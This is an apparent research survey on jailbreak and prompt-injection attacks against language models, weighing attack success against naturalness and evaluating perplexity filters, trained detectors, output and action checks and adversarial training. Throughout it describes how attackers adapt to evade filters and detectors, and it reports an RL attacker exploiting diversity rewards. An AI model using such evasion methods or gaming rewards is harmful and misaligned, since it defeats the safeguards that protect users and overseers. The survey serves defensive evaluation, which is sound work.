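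The ranking of the two methods also changed when they were tested under the same limits. TextFooler's originally reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but it was measured under looser limits. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches under TextFooler's limits, GeneticAttack's succeeded on 95.0% of texts and TextFooler's on 91.1%. Under the tightened limits, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%, a difference that could be due to chance with 1,000 texts. GeneticAttack's search needed at least 40 times as many queries to the classifier, so TextFooler's may still be the better choice when queries are limited.

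### One perplexity limit for every jailbreak

Research on jailbreaks had a similar problem, because studies compared the success rates of attacks that produced gibberish with those of attacks that produced fluent text. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) proposed one naturalness limit for all attacks. An attack counts only if every stretch of eight tokens in it stays below a fixed perplexity, which is set high enough to let 99.9% of ordinary text through. Perplexity is measured with a bigram model, which predicts each token from only the one before it, using counts from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and forum posts.

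A bigram model is crude, but it gives an attack the same score whatever the target. Anyone can look up which token pairs made an attack fail, and a table of counts has no neural network for an attacker to fool. Its counts come mostly from English text, though. When Boreiko and colleagues translated their test requests, the limit rejected 69% of the Finnish versions and 29% of the German ones, compared with 0.3% of the English originals.

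They tested five attacks on ten models with 300 harmful requests, and measured the share of requests for which an attack drew a harmful reply. GCG is the gradient-guided token search of Zou and colleagues. PRS changes tokens at random inside a hand-written template and keeps the changes that help. The other three are designed to take fluency into account: AutoDAN evolves hand-written prompts, BEAST adds words that a language model considers likely, and PAIR has a language model rewrite the request. The researchers first applied the limit to the finished attacks, then adapted each attack to search only texts within it.

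| Attack | No limit | Limit applied afterwards | Attack adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

When the attacks are adapted to the limit, they rank in the same order as with no limit. Applying the limit to finished attacks instead puts AutoDAN first and PRS last, which suggests that fluent attacks are the main threat. PRS loses 7 points at this limit after adaptation, compared with 89 when the limit is applied afterwards. Filtering old attacks shows how unnatural they happened to be, but gives little information about how much strength they would lose if they were made more natural.

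The limit is also so loose that the adapted attacks meet it while still looking like jumbled words. The median perplexity of PRS's text under Llama-2-7B fell from about 784,000 to 56,000 after adaptation, whereas the prompts from FLRT's search averaged 32.9 under the same model. The PRS figures cover short stretches of text, which tend to score higher than whole prompts, but this can't explain most of the gap.

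Attack success falls quickly as the limit gets stricter. Against Llama-2-7B on the first 50 requests, PRS succeeded 90% of the time with no limit and 62% with the standard limit. With a stricter limit that still lets through 95% of ordinary text, it struggled to exceed 25%.

### Fidelity to user prompts in Jailbreak-Zero

*Jailbreak-Zero*, from researchers at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, measures naturalness against text that people typed to a chatbot. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on user prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users chose to share. They then compared the perplexity of real user prompts with that of the attacks:

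$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{users}}}{\text{PPL}_p}$$

$P$ is the number of harm categories, and $\text{PPL}_p$ is the perplexity of the attacks in category $p$. The fine-tuned GPT-2 computes perplexity for both the attacks and the user prompts. If user prompts have a perplexity of 40 and the attacks in every category have a perplexity of 80, the fidelity is 0.5. Attacks that are as predictable as user prompts score 1, and more predictable attacks score higher.

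In the main experiments, Gemma 3 27B writes the attacks, Llama 3.1 8B is the target, and Llama Guard 3 judges the replies in 14 categories. The attack success rate is the share of prompts for which all five sampled replies are unsafe. This is a strict standard, since a prompt that draws an unsafe reply 80% of the time would meet it in only about a third of trials.

One way to raise fidelity is guided decoding, which blends two models' predictions each time the attacker picks a token:

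$$(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{attacker}}(\text{token}) + \alpha\,p_{\text{users}}(\text{token})$$

Here $p_{\text{users}}$ comes from a model tuned to user prompts. With $\alpha = 0.2$, if the attacker gives a word a probability of 0.01 and the user model gives it 0.20, the combined probability is 0.048, so the attacker becomes almost five times as likely to write that word. A tester can change $\alpha$ without retraining anything, which *Jailbreak-Zero* presents as an advantage. However, the two models must divide text into the same tokens.

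The other way is to train the attacker with direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of texts and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. To improve success, the researchers paired successful attacks with mostly unsuccessful ones. To improve fidelity, they paired two successful attacks and preferred the one with lower perplexity under the tuned GPT-2.

For each step toward naturalness, the last column of the table shows how many points of success the attacker loses for every 0.01 of fidelity it gains over the row above.

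| Attacker | Attack success rate | Fidelity | Price per 0.01 of fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.1% | 0.475 | – |
| Untrained, guided with $\alpha = 0.1$ | 18.9% | 0.483 | 2.8 |
| Untrained, guided with $\alpha = 0.2$ | 12.6% | 0.498 | 4.2 |
| Trained for success | 56.2% | 0.433 | – |
| Also trained on 500 fidelity pairs per category | 53.5% | 0.520 | 0.3 |
| Also trained on 1,000 fidelity pairs per category | 50.9% | 0.553 | 0.8 |

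Over its whole range, guided decoding lowers attack success by 8.5 points and raises fidelity by 0.023, a loss of 3.7 points per 0.01 of fidelity. Preference training lowers attack success by 5.3 points and raises fidelity by 0.120, a loss of 0.44 points per 0.01, or about an eighth as much. In relative terms, guided decoding eliminates 40% of the attacker's successes for a 5% rise in fidelity, while preference training eliminates 9% for a 28% rise.

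How the pairs are built probably explains much of this difference. Guided decoding pushes every token towards what users write, including the tokens that make the attack work. In a fidelity pair both attacks work, so training favours the one with more ordinary wording and never rewards harmless text for being natural.

Along both curves, each further gain in fidelity reduces attack strength by more than the last, so both bulge outwards like the ideal front. Each curve has only three points and no error ranges, so its shape is uncertain. The trained attackers' successful attacks also became less varied, which neither score measures. As fidelity rose, the average number of distinct topics among 1,000 successful attacks fell from 182 to 169.

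One trained attacker beats the untrained one on every measure. The researchers removed near-duplicates from its success pairs and added 1,000 fidelity pairs per category.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained for success, diversity and fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 21.1% | 48.4% |
| Fidelity | 0.475 | 0.506 |
| Categories with success above 10% | 9 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Distinct topics | 196 | 321 |

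The untrained attacker was therefore well inside the Pareto front, and the steep trade-off on its curve came mainly from the method. Among the trained attackers, the one with the highest success rate has the lowest fidelity, so a trade-off remains. An attacker that beats a baseline on every measure may still not be Pareto-optimal, since an attacker nobody has trained yet may beat both.

These results are only indirect evidence about attackers trained by online reinforcement learning. The attackers here were trained by preference optimization on a fixed collection of attacks. An online attacker keeps generating new attacks during training, so it can search for flaws in the fidelity score. It might therefore gain less real naturalness for the same drop in attack success.

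Fidelity is a proxy based on perplexity, and the same tuned GPT-2 was used to select the training pairs and measure the result. Some of the rise from 0.433 to 0.553 may therefore reflect quirks in how that model scores text. Fluently worded requests can also be uncommon, such as the published examples that present harmful requests as research for a thriller or as historical analysis.

### RL-Hammer and readability without a reward for it

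Online reinforcement learning can produce readable attacks even when the reward has no naturalness term. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) presents RL-Hammer, a prompt-injection attacker trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Given a task such as unlocking the user's front door, it writes the text that the target will find in a tool's output. The reward includes no fluency score, and the researchers removed the KL penalty because even the smallest weight they tried, 0.01, noticeably lowered the reward.

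The attacks still read as ordinary English, polite in one training run and commanding in another. Wen and colleagues explain that a language model keeps writing fluent sentences as long as training doesn't collapse. The objective also omits the entropy bonus that pushed Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker towards incoherent text.

A formatting rule helped prevent collapse. The attacker had to put its attack between special markers, and it earned a reward only if the attack succeeded and the format was correct. The attacker wrote fluently by default, but without this rule its outputs became long and repetitive, and sometimes turned into gibberish.

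The researchers also tried a separate reward for correct formatting. The attacker quickly learned the format and neglected the attack, so its success rate stayed low even when the formatting reward had a small weight. The easy reward crowded out the rare one, as can also happen with a mathematics model. Using the format as a gate, so that the attacker earned the success reward only when its output was correctly formatted, solved the problem.

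RL-Hammer got GPT-4o to carry out the injected action with the correct details in 98% of 100 test tasks, and GPT-5 in 72%. Most of the detectors tested missed most of these attacks, and adding a detector's verdict to the reward made the attacks even harder to detect.

RL-Hammer tends to wrap every task in nearly the same sentences, so its KL divergence from ordinary tool outputs is probably large.

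Wen and colleagues added rewards for diversity, and the attacker exploited each one. When rewarded for low word overlap, the attacker cut the overlap between attacks from 0.56 to 0.02, mostly by changing letter case and wording, while similarity in meaning rose from 0.65 to 0.72. When rewarded for different meanings, it cut similarity in meaning to 0.36 by beginning each attack with a different irrelevant question. When a language-model judge scored diversity, judged similarity fell from 0.96 to 0, but similarity in meaning was still 0.66.

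The success rate was at least 97% in all these runs, so greater diversity barely reduced measured success. It probably did reduce naturalness, since stray capitals and unrelated questions look odd in a tool's output, but the diversity results include no naturalness score.

### AutoInject and the user's own task

A prompt injection can also look normal in its effects. If an agent carries out the attacker's task and still does what the user asked, the user has little reason to investigate. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, use this idea in AutoInject, whose attacker earns

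$$0.7\,S + 0.3\,U + \gamma\,C$$

$S$ is the score for the injected task, $U$ is the score for the user's own task, and $C$ is a language model's estimate of the probability that the new attack is better than the best one so far. Failed attempts get different values of $C$, so the attacker can learn before its first success. The weight on $C$, $\gamma$, falls from 0.8 to 0.1 during training.

The attacker, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, writes a short suffix that goes after a fixed injection template. It has up to 260 attempts at each pair of a user task and an injected task. The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the target carries out the injected task. The last column of the table is calculated from the two rates, using the bounds on joint success from the discussion of weighted sums.

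| Target | User's task done, no attack | User's task done, under attack | Attack success rate | Possible share of pairs with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.5% | 41.8% | 58.0% | 0–42% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 39.2% | 60.4% | 48.0% | 8–48% |
| GPT-5 nano | 80.4% | 90.2% | 11.5% | 2–11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.0% | 98.5% | 12.6% | 11–13% |

On three targets, the user's task appears to get done more often under attack than without one. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reward for $U$, but their counting rule alone could produce the same result. When every attack on a pair fails, the user's task counts as done if the agent completed it in any attempt. An agent that completes a task half the time would get credit for it 99.9% of the time after ten independent attempts. On GPT-5 nano's banking tasks, the user's task was done in 87.5% of pairs both with the full version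 of AutoInject and with a version that never updated its attacker.

Almost every successful attack on Claude must have left the user's task intact, but the published rates for Gemini don't settle how many did.

Reusing a finished suffix on new tasks removes the benefit of picking the best of many attempts. On eight new pairs from several kinds of application, the suffixes succeeded 48% of the time against GPT-4o mini, and completion of the user's task fell from 75% to 38%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the suffixes succeeded 56% of the time, and completion fell from 50% to 7%. When only the user's task changed and the injected task stayed the same, completion matched or exceeded the no-attack rate on three of four targets. It is therefore much harder to keep the user's task intact when an attack has to work everywhere.

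AutoInject's suffixes are often nonsensical, so preserving the user's task does not make the text natural. The attacker's instructions included examples of nonsense strings, which inclined the starting model to write nonsense before any training. Against most targets, training used a KL penalty with a weight of 1, which kept the attacker close to that starting model. RL-Hammer's attacks remained readable without a penalty. In both systems, the starting model and its instructions probably affected the style of the attacks more than the presence or absence of a penalty did.

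### How to read a measured curve

A measured trade-off curve shows the best attackers built so far, so it is a lower bound on what attackers can achieve. In 2023, Jain and colleagues could not produce jailbreaks that both succeeded and had low perplexity. Boreiko and colleagues later adapted PRS to the same kind of windowed perplexity filter and succeeded on 62% of requests against Llama-2-7B, a model with more safety training than those in the earlier tests. The optimizer matters even when the reward stays the same. When Chen and colleagues replaced their trained attacker with a random search against Gemini 2.5 Flash, attack success fell from 58% to 34% and completion of the user's task fell from 42% to 20%.

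If measurements show that an attacker loses much of its strength when its text must stay natural, that is weak evidence that a defence works, because a better attacker may lose less. A small measured loss is much stronger evidence of a problem, provided that the scores for attack strength and naturalness are accurate. If the judge counts harmless replies as successes, or the attacker has exploited the naturalness score, the measured curve can overstate what attackers can do.

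The choice of judge can shift a whole trade-off curve. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 replies by hand and compared several judges with the labels. The judge in their main experiments missed 18% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless ones, so if an attacker truly succeeded half the time, it would measure a success rate of 43%. For the same attacker, an early version of Llama Guard, which missed 52% and wrongly flagged 8%, would measure 28%. Llama 3 70B with their own prompt, which missed 6% and wrongly flagged 10%, would measure 52%. The highest and lowest figures differ by 24 points, more than three times what PRS lost by meeting the bigram limit.

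Judges can also change a curve's slope. If more natural attacks tend to draw vaguer replies and the judge misses harm in vague replies, the curve will overstate how much attack strength falls as naturalness increases.

The definition of success affects the measured success rate as much as the choice of judge does. *Jailbreak-Zero* reports a success rate of 21.1% for its untrained attacker against Llama 3.1 8B and 99.5% for the same attacker against GPT-4o. In the second test, a harmful request counts as a success if any of 30 selected prompts works. If the prompts were independent, a success rate of 16% per prompt would be enough to produce the 99.5%.

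A naturalness constraint may also increase the computation an attack needs instead of lowering its success rate. PRS succeeded on 62% of requests against Llama-2-7B whether the perplexity limit came from a bigram model or from Llama-2-7B itself. The median attack took about 1.5 times as much computation as an unconstrained one under the bigram limit, but nearly seven times as much under the Llama-2-7B limit. If attackers had only three times the unconstrained computation, the Llama-2-7B limit would look far more effective. Boreiko and colleagues regard that as a false sense of security, since an attacker with enough computation succeeds equally often under both.

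Finally, a curve measured on one target may not hold for another. The adapted PRS attack succeeded on 45% of requests against Gemma-7B and 96% against Llama-3.1-8B. The ranking of attacks can also change. The adapted GCG beat AutoDAN 24% to 0% on Llama-2-7B, but AutoDAN beat it 50% to 30% on Gemma-2-2B. A trained attacker also specializes in the targets it was trained against. The RL-Hammer attacker that succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o succeeded 56% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and never against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

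The target changes when developers train it on the attacks they find. *Jailbreak-Zero* describes two rounds of such training, each with a new attacker trained against the updated target. The trained attacker's success rate fell from 48.4% to 39.4%, and the untrained attacker's from 21.1% to 13.7%. The results for these rounds include diversity but not fidelity, so the trained attacker may have kept much of its success by becoming less natural.

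## What the trade-off curves imply for anomaly detectors

A perplexity filter is the simplest anomaly detector for text. The trade-off curve shows how often attackers can still succeed after adapting to the filter. Whether the filter is worth having also depends on how many harmless prompts it flags.

### How a perplexity filter works

A whole-prompt filter computes the perplexity of the entire input under a reference model and flags the input if the result exceeds a threshold $T$. A windowed filter divides the input into short stretches and flags it if any stretch $W$ exceeds the threshold:

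$$\max_{W}\ \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right) > T$$

Suppose a 20-token request has an average log-probability of −3 per token, and the 20 tokens of nonsense after it average −10. The whole prompt averages −6.5, which gives a perplexity of about 665, so it passes a whole-prompt filter with a threshold of 1,000. A filter that scores ten-token windows flags the prompt, because the nonsense alone has a perplexity of about 22,000.

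A windowed filter also has more chances to flag harmless text. If each window of ordinary text has a 0.3% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless message of 30 windows has about a 9% chance of setting off the filter.

Designers set the perplexity threshold in several ways. Jain and colleagues used the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. For the windowed filter, they used the highest perplexity of any ten-token window in those prompts. None of the requests triggers the filter on its own, so only what an attacker adds can trigger it. *Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) uses a fixed value of 1,000 from earlier work. Boreiko and colleagues chose a limit that lets 99.9% of ordinary text through.

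The last method controls the false-positive rate directly if the sample of ordinary text resembles what the target's users send. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal state, recommends calibrating on realistic traffic and treating the calibration data as part of the detector's security configuration. Published results can still be too favourable. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which re-evaluates prompt-injection detectors, sets each threshold on the same harmless texts it uses for testing, and notes that a real deployment would have to choose the threshold in advance.

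### Where a filter cuts the curve

If an attacker knows about a filter, its best option is the most successful attack that still passes. A filter that requires naturalness of at least $c$ therefore leaves a success rate of

$$S^*(c) = \max\{S : N \ge c\}$$

Suppose the best attackers succeed 80% of the time against each of two targets when there is no filter. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 lowers this to 75% on the first target, where the trade-off curve is nearly flat, and to 30% on the second, where it is steep. The filter blocks the same harmless prompts in both cases, since this depends on how users write. It reduces attacks more when attackers lose more of their success by writing more naturally.

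The limit that rejects one in 1,000 ordinary texts lowered the success rate of the adapted PRS attack against Llama-2-7B by 28 points. A stricter limit lowered it by about another 37 points, but it rejects 50 in 1,000 ordinary texts.

Since a measured curve is only a lower bound on what attackers can do, the filter may leave more success than these figures suggest.

### A token search against two filters

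In 2023, Jain and colleagues tested the whole-prompt and windowed filters against Zou and colleagues' token search. Without a filter, Vicuna-7B gave harmful replies to 79% of requests with the search's suffixes added, and Guanaco-7B to 96%. The whole-prompt filter let through 1% of the attacks on one of five models and none on the others. The windowed filter let through none.

Jain and colleagues then added perplexity to the search's objective. With a weight of 0.1, the attacks nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one, which they note is about the rate for the same requests with no attack. At larger weights, the attack stopped working.

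An attack must both succeed and pass the filter. In a further experiment with the same weight, the standard version of the attack succeeded 32% of the time on average and passed the windowed filter 17% of the time. The best variant succeeded 52% of the time and passed 32% of the time, so at most 32% of its attacks could have done both. The measured curve was steep, which made the windowed filter look like a strong defence, but much of the steepness came from the search method, since the adapted PRS attack later did far better under a similar limit.

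A perplexity filter can't lower the success rate below what plain harmful requests achieve. Guanaco-7B complied with 31% of the requests when they had no suffix, and the threshold guarantees that those requests pass the filter.

The next table shows how many ordinary instructions each filter wrongly flagged. The instructions come from AlpacaEval, a standard test of helpfulness, and each target model computed the perplexities for its own filter.

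| Model | Flagged by the whole-prompt filter | Flagged by the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

The windowed filter flagged fewer prompts than the whole-prompt filter on two models, which is possible because each filter has its own threshold. Even with the same rule for setting the threshold, the windowed filter's false-positive rate was more than six times as high on Guanaco as on ChatGLM. AdvBench may also be a poor basis for the threshold, because its prompts are short English requests, while ordinary instructions vary more in content and format.

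Jain and colleagues conclude that rejecting one in ten ordinary prompts would be untenable. They suggest sending high-perplexity prompts to another defence instead of discarding them, or using the filter to help identify malicious users.

### Low-perplexity suffixes

Li and Liu measured what a perplexity filter does to suffixes that already have low perplexity. They tested 13 models on 520 harmful requests. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which at least one of eight suffixes drew a reply that complied and stayed on topic. They also tested Llama Guard 3 as an output classifier, which reads the target's reply and blocks it if it is harmful.

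| Suffixes | No defence | Perplexity filter | Output classifier | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 54.4% | 52.7% | 6.1% | At most 6.1% |
| Token search | 64.7% | 1.0% | 8.5% | At most 1.0% |
| Low perplexity | 76.9% | 76.0% | 17.5% | 16.6–17.5% |

The filter cuts the token search's success rate to almost zero but lowers that of the low-perplexity suffixes by less than one point. Without a defence, these suffixes are both more successful and more natural than those from the token search, so in this comparison there is no trade-off between strength and naturalness for a defender to exploit. The low-perplexity suffixes have a median perplexity of 23, and a threshold low enough to catch them would also reject a lot of ordinary text.

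This filter is loose. It scores the request and suffix together, and its threshold of 1,000 is higher than the random strings' average perplexity of 871. A windowed filter would probably catch more of these strings. Li and Liu likewise suggest that scoring the suffix alone might close some of the gap for their own attack, but they didn't test this.

The output classifier cuts all three success rates by roughly 50 to 60 points, because it checks the content of the reply rather than the style of the prompt. On a graph of success against naturalness, it lowers the whole curve, while a perplexity filter removes only the part on the unnatural side of its threshold. The low-perplexity suffixes still succeed about twice as often as the next best method. Li and Liu attribute this lead to the variety of their eight suffixes, which tend to fail on different requests.

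### Fluent attacks and small changes to the input

Some defences change the input instead of scoring it. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the target's replies. A paraphrasing defence has another language model reword the prompt before the target receives it. A fluent attack that depends on its exact wording can pass a perplexity filter and still fail against these defences.

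*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares several attacks on Llama-3-8B under these defences. Two of the attacks are COLD-Attack, an earlier method whose objective includes fluency, and DJA, the paper's own method. The success rate is the share of harmful requests that drew a reply scoring at least 0.6 on a scale that combines harmfulness with qualities such as relevance and coherence.

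| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token search | 42% | 0% | 2% | 12% |
| COLD-Attack | 35% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| DJA | 100% | 87% | 99% | 98% |

COLD-Attack keeps about three-quarters of its successes under the perplexity filter but almost none under the other two defences. Its low perplexity is therefore weak evidence that it would still work after a small change to its wording. A developer who plotted only perplexity would conclude that the attack is hard to stop, although SmoothLLM stops nearly all of it.

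DJA loses only one or two points under each of these defences, so we can't conclude that they work in general. Changing the input can also make the target model less useful. In tests by Jain and colleagues, paraphrasing cut the attack success rate against Vicuna from 79% to 5%, but lowered performance on ordinary instructions by roughly 10% to 15%, depending on the model.

### Attackers that adapt to a detector

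*The Attacker Moves Second* reports the broadest test of defences against adaptive attackers. The researchers attacked 12 published defences with reinforcement learning, other automated searches and a competition with more than 500 human participants, choosing and adapting their methods for each defence. Their success rates exceeded 90% against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

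Four of the defences were detectors trained to recognize attacks. The automated attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. According to the study, many successful injections were not obviously harmful, especially out of context, so the detectors couldn't flag them without flagging many more harmless texts. It also found that combining several detectors did not solve the problem. On the trade-off curve, then, attack success stays high even for text that looks ordinary. RL-Hammer's results support this, since most of the tested detectors missed its injections.

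The study deliberately gave its attackers plenty of computing power and gave the automated attack the detector's confidence score after each attempt. The results show that these detectors can be broken, but not how often an attacker with less information and a small budget would succeed.

### The case for keeping detectors

The same study still describes detectors as a useful but limited part of a defence, because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) supports this. It tested eight published types of jailbreak against systems with safety filters and found much lower success rates than attack papers usually report. Existing filters easily detected some attacks with reported success rates above 90% against unfiltered models. Attacks designed to disguise their meaning evaded the filters more often. These results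 are compatible with *The Attacker Moves Second* because they mostly concern attacks that nobody had adapted to the filters.

Defenders also argue that a detector makes an attack require more computation. Jain and colleagues consider computation the most realistic limit on an attacker, and say that a defence that greatly increases the amount required has value even if imperfect. One example is the limit that made PRS need nearly seven times as much computation. *The Attacker Moves Second* takes a stricter view, that a defence shouldn't count as computationally secure if a cluster of ordinary hardware can break it in a day. Which view is more relevant depends on the attacker. A sevenfold increase matters to someone who needs a new attack for each of thousands of requests, but probably not to someone who needs to succeed once.

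Defenders can also update a detector as attacks change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained one on a month of data and tested it on later prompts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 98.0% of jailbreaks without further training and 99.8% with weekly retraining. Retraining on the detector's own labels worked as well as retraining on correct ones. These results are good evidence about gradual changes in the attacks people send, but much weaker evidence about an attacker who optimizes against the detector between updates.

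In the last column of Li and Liu's results, adding the perplexity filter to the output classifier reduces the token search's success rate from 8.5% to at most 1.0%, but it reduces the strongest attack's success rate by less than one point. Two layers that each missed 20% of attacks would together miss only 4% if their errors were independent, but an attacker can make the errors dependent by looking for inputs that both layers miss.

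### One attack in 10,000 prompts

A detector also has to be useful when attacks are rare. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate limits the performance of systems that detect intruders on computer networks. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm without considering how rare the event is.

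Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1%. Among a million prompts, there are 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless prompts. The detector catches 90 attacks and wrongly flags 9,999 harmless prompts. Precision, the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks, is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

Even detecting every attack would raise precision to only 1.0%. To make half of the alarms correct, the designer would have to reduce the false-positive rate to about 0.009%, or one harmless prompt in 11,000. At the 8.9% average false-positive rate of Jain and colleagues' windowed filter, precision would be about 0.1%.

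Tests often contain a far higher proportion of attacks than real traffic does, which hides this problem. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, reports that an unchanged detector's precision falls from 89.3% to 7.0% when the ratio of harmless inputs to injections rises from 9:1 to 999:1.

AUROC, a common summary score, doesn't reveal the problem either. It is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, but with a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, its precision is 7.6% when 2% of agent runs contain an attack and 0.4% when 0.1% do.

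Precision also depends on the choice of harmless examples. At the 2% attack rate, the same detector's precision is 11.7% if the harmless runs are all ordinary and 3.9% if they are all hard to distinguish from attacks. Natural attacks lower precision further, because a detector strict enough to catch them also has to flag the ordinary inputs they resemble.

*Beyond AUROC* recommends setting a strict limit on false positives and reporting the detection rate for each family of attacks separately. An average could hide the trade-off between success and naturalness. For example, if 80% of the attacks in a test are gibberish and 20% are fluent, a perplexity filter might catch all the gibberish and none of the fluent attacks. Its overall detection rate would be 80%, but an attacker who used only fluent attacks would never be caught.

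The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens to a flagged input. *PromptShield* (2025) examined a popular detector that caught 22.8% of prompt injections and wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless inputs. The paper describes it as doubtful that any provider would deploy a detector that blocks so much harmless use. But if a flag only leads to a second, more resource-intensive check, low precision may be tolerable. In the example with a million prompts, the first detector flags 10,089. Suppose the second check also catches 90% of attacks, wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts and makes its errors independently. It then flags 81 attacks and about 100 harmless prompts, so precision rises to 45%, and only 1% of the traffic needs the second check. However, the system now misses 19 attacks instead of 10.

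### Checking replies and actions

An attacker can phrase a harmful request in an ordinary way, but the reply usually has to contain something harmful for the attack to be worth making. Checking the output therefore has an advantage over checking the prompt. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) tested its own jailbreak method on Qwen2.5-7B with several defences. A perplexity filter did not lower the method's success rate. With Llama Guard 3 checking the prompts, the method succeeded on 47% of requests. When Llama Guard 3 checked the replies instead, the success rate fell from 86% to 28%. With an output filter developed in the same study, every tested method had a success rate between 1% and 4%.

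These results are for attacks that were not trained against the output filters. An adaptive attacker might find harmful replies that the filter accepts. The number of harmless replies a filter blocks also matters, for instance when a nurse asks about overdoses or a novelist describes a murder.

For an agent that reads email or browses the web, the harm usually lies in an action, such as making a payment or uploading a file. Checking only consequential actions can make alarms more reliable. Suppose all 100 attacks in a million prompts lead to an attempted payment, while only 1% of harmless prompts do. Then 100 of about 10,100 attempted payments come from attacks. A check with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 47% on these payments, compared with 0.9% when it screens every prompt.

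*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes this point about scams that use generated voices and images. It suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases, and argues that more false alarms are acceptable when the possible harm is large. For example, a phone call to confirm a large transfer is a small inconvenience, while blocking routine calls would be a serious one.

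Action checks also need testing against adaptive attackers. MELON, one of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent attempts the same actions both times, MELON treats them as the result of an injected instruction. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about this defence, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

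### Training the target against a learned attacker

Developers can also train the target to resist attacks, which removes successful attacks from the curve instead of blocking them. But *The Attacker Moves Second* reports attack success rates of 96% to 100% against three defences that had trained their models on attacks made in advance. According to the paper, in earlier work on images, training gave meaningful robustness only when new attacks were optimized during training.

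GPT-Red applies this idea on a large scale. Wallace and colleagues train the attacker alongside a varied group of target models. In their smaller experiments, targets became more robust when trained against a learning attacker than against a fixed one. An attacker that trained alone learned mainly to beat its current target and was more likely to settle into a few strategies.

The scenarios come from tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models, such as searching the web, reading email or editing code. Each scenario specifies what the attacker controls and what counts as success. The attacker can usually change a single tool response or a few unimportant files, but not the user's instructions. This approach to realism differs from a fluency score because GPT-Red can write any text in the part of the scenario that a real outsider could change, as long as it passes the checks on format,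 length and plausibility. Its attacks may therefore be realistic in where they appear and what they do, but still look odd to a reader.

OpenAI announced in July 2026 that GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting a price to $0.50 and canceling another customer's order. The GPT-Red paper cautions that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

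OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. The reported results vary with how far the test is from the training attacks:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% of attempts succeed |
| GPT-Red in the scenarios from the human comparison | Under 4% of attempts succeed |
| "Fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the target's own reasoning | Resists 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
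| Strong attacks, datasets and domains excluded from training | Resists between just over 50% and 89% |

The last row is the most informative about new attacks, and it shows much weaker resistance than the first. For the strong attacks in that row, the researchers trained on the less successful half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested on the more successful half. Some ambiguous or wrongly scored cases prevent any model from reaching 100%. In the second row, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 during the test, but it had learned to attack earlier models, so an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might do better.

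A model can also resist attacks by refusing to do much. OpenAI says it checked for this and found that GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and did not refuse legitimate requests by default. The GPT-Red paper still describes robustness as far from solved. It adds that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and attacks that use images.

Training and filtering can complement each other. A filter pushes attackers towards ordinary-looking text, where a target trained on realistic attacks should be strongest. A target trained only on realistic attacks might still fail on gibberish, which a filter can catch with little compute.

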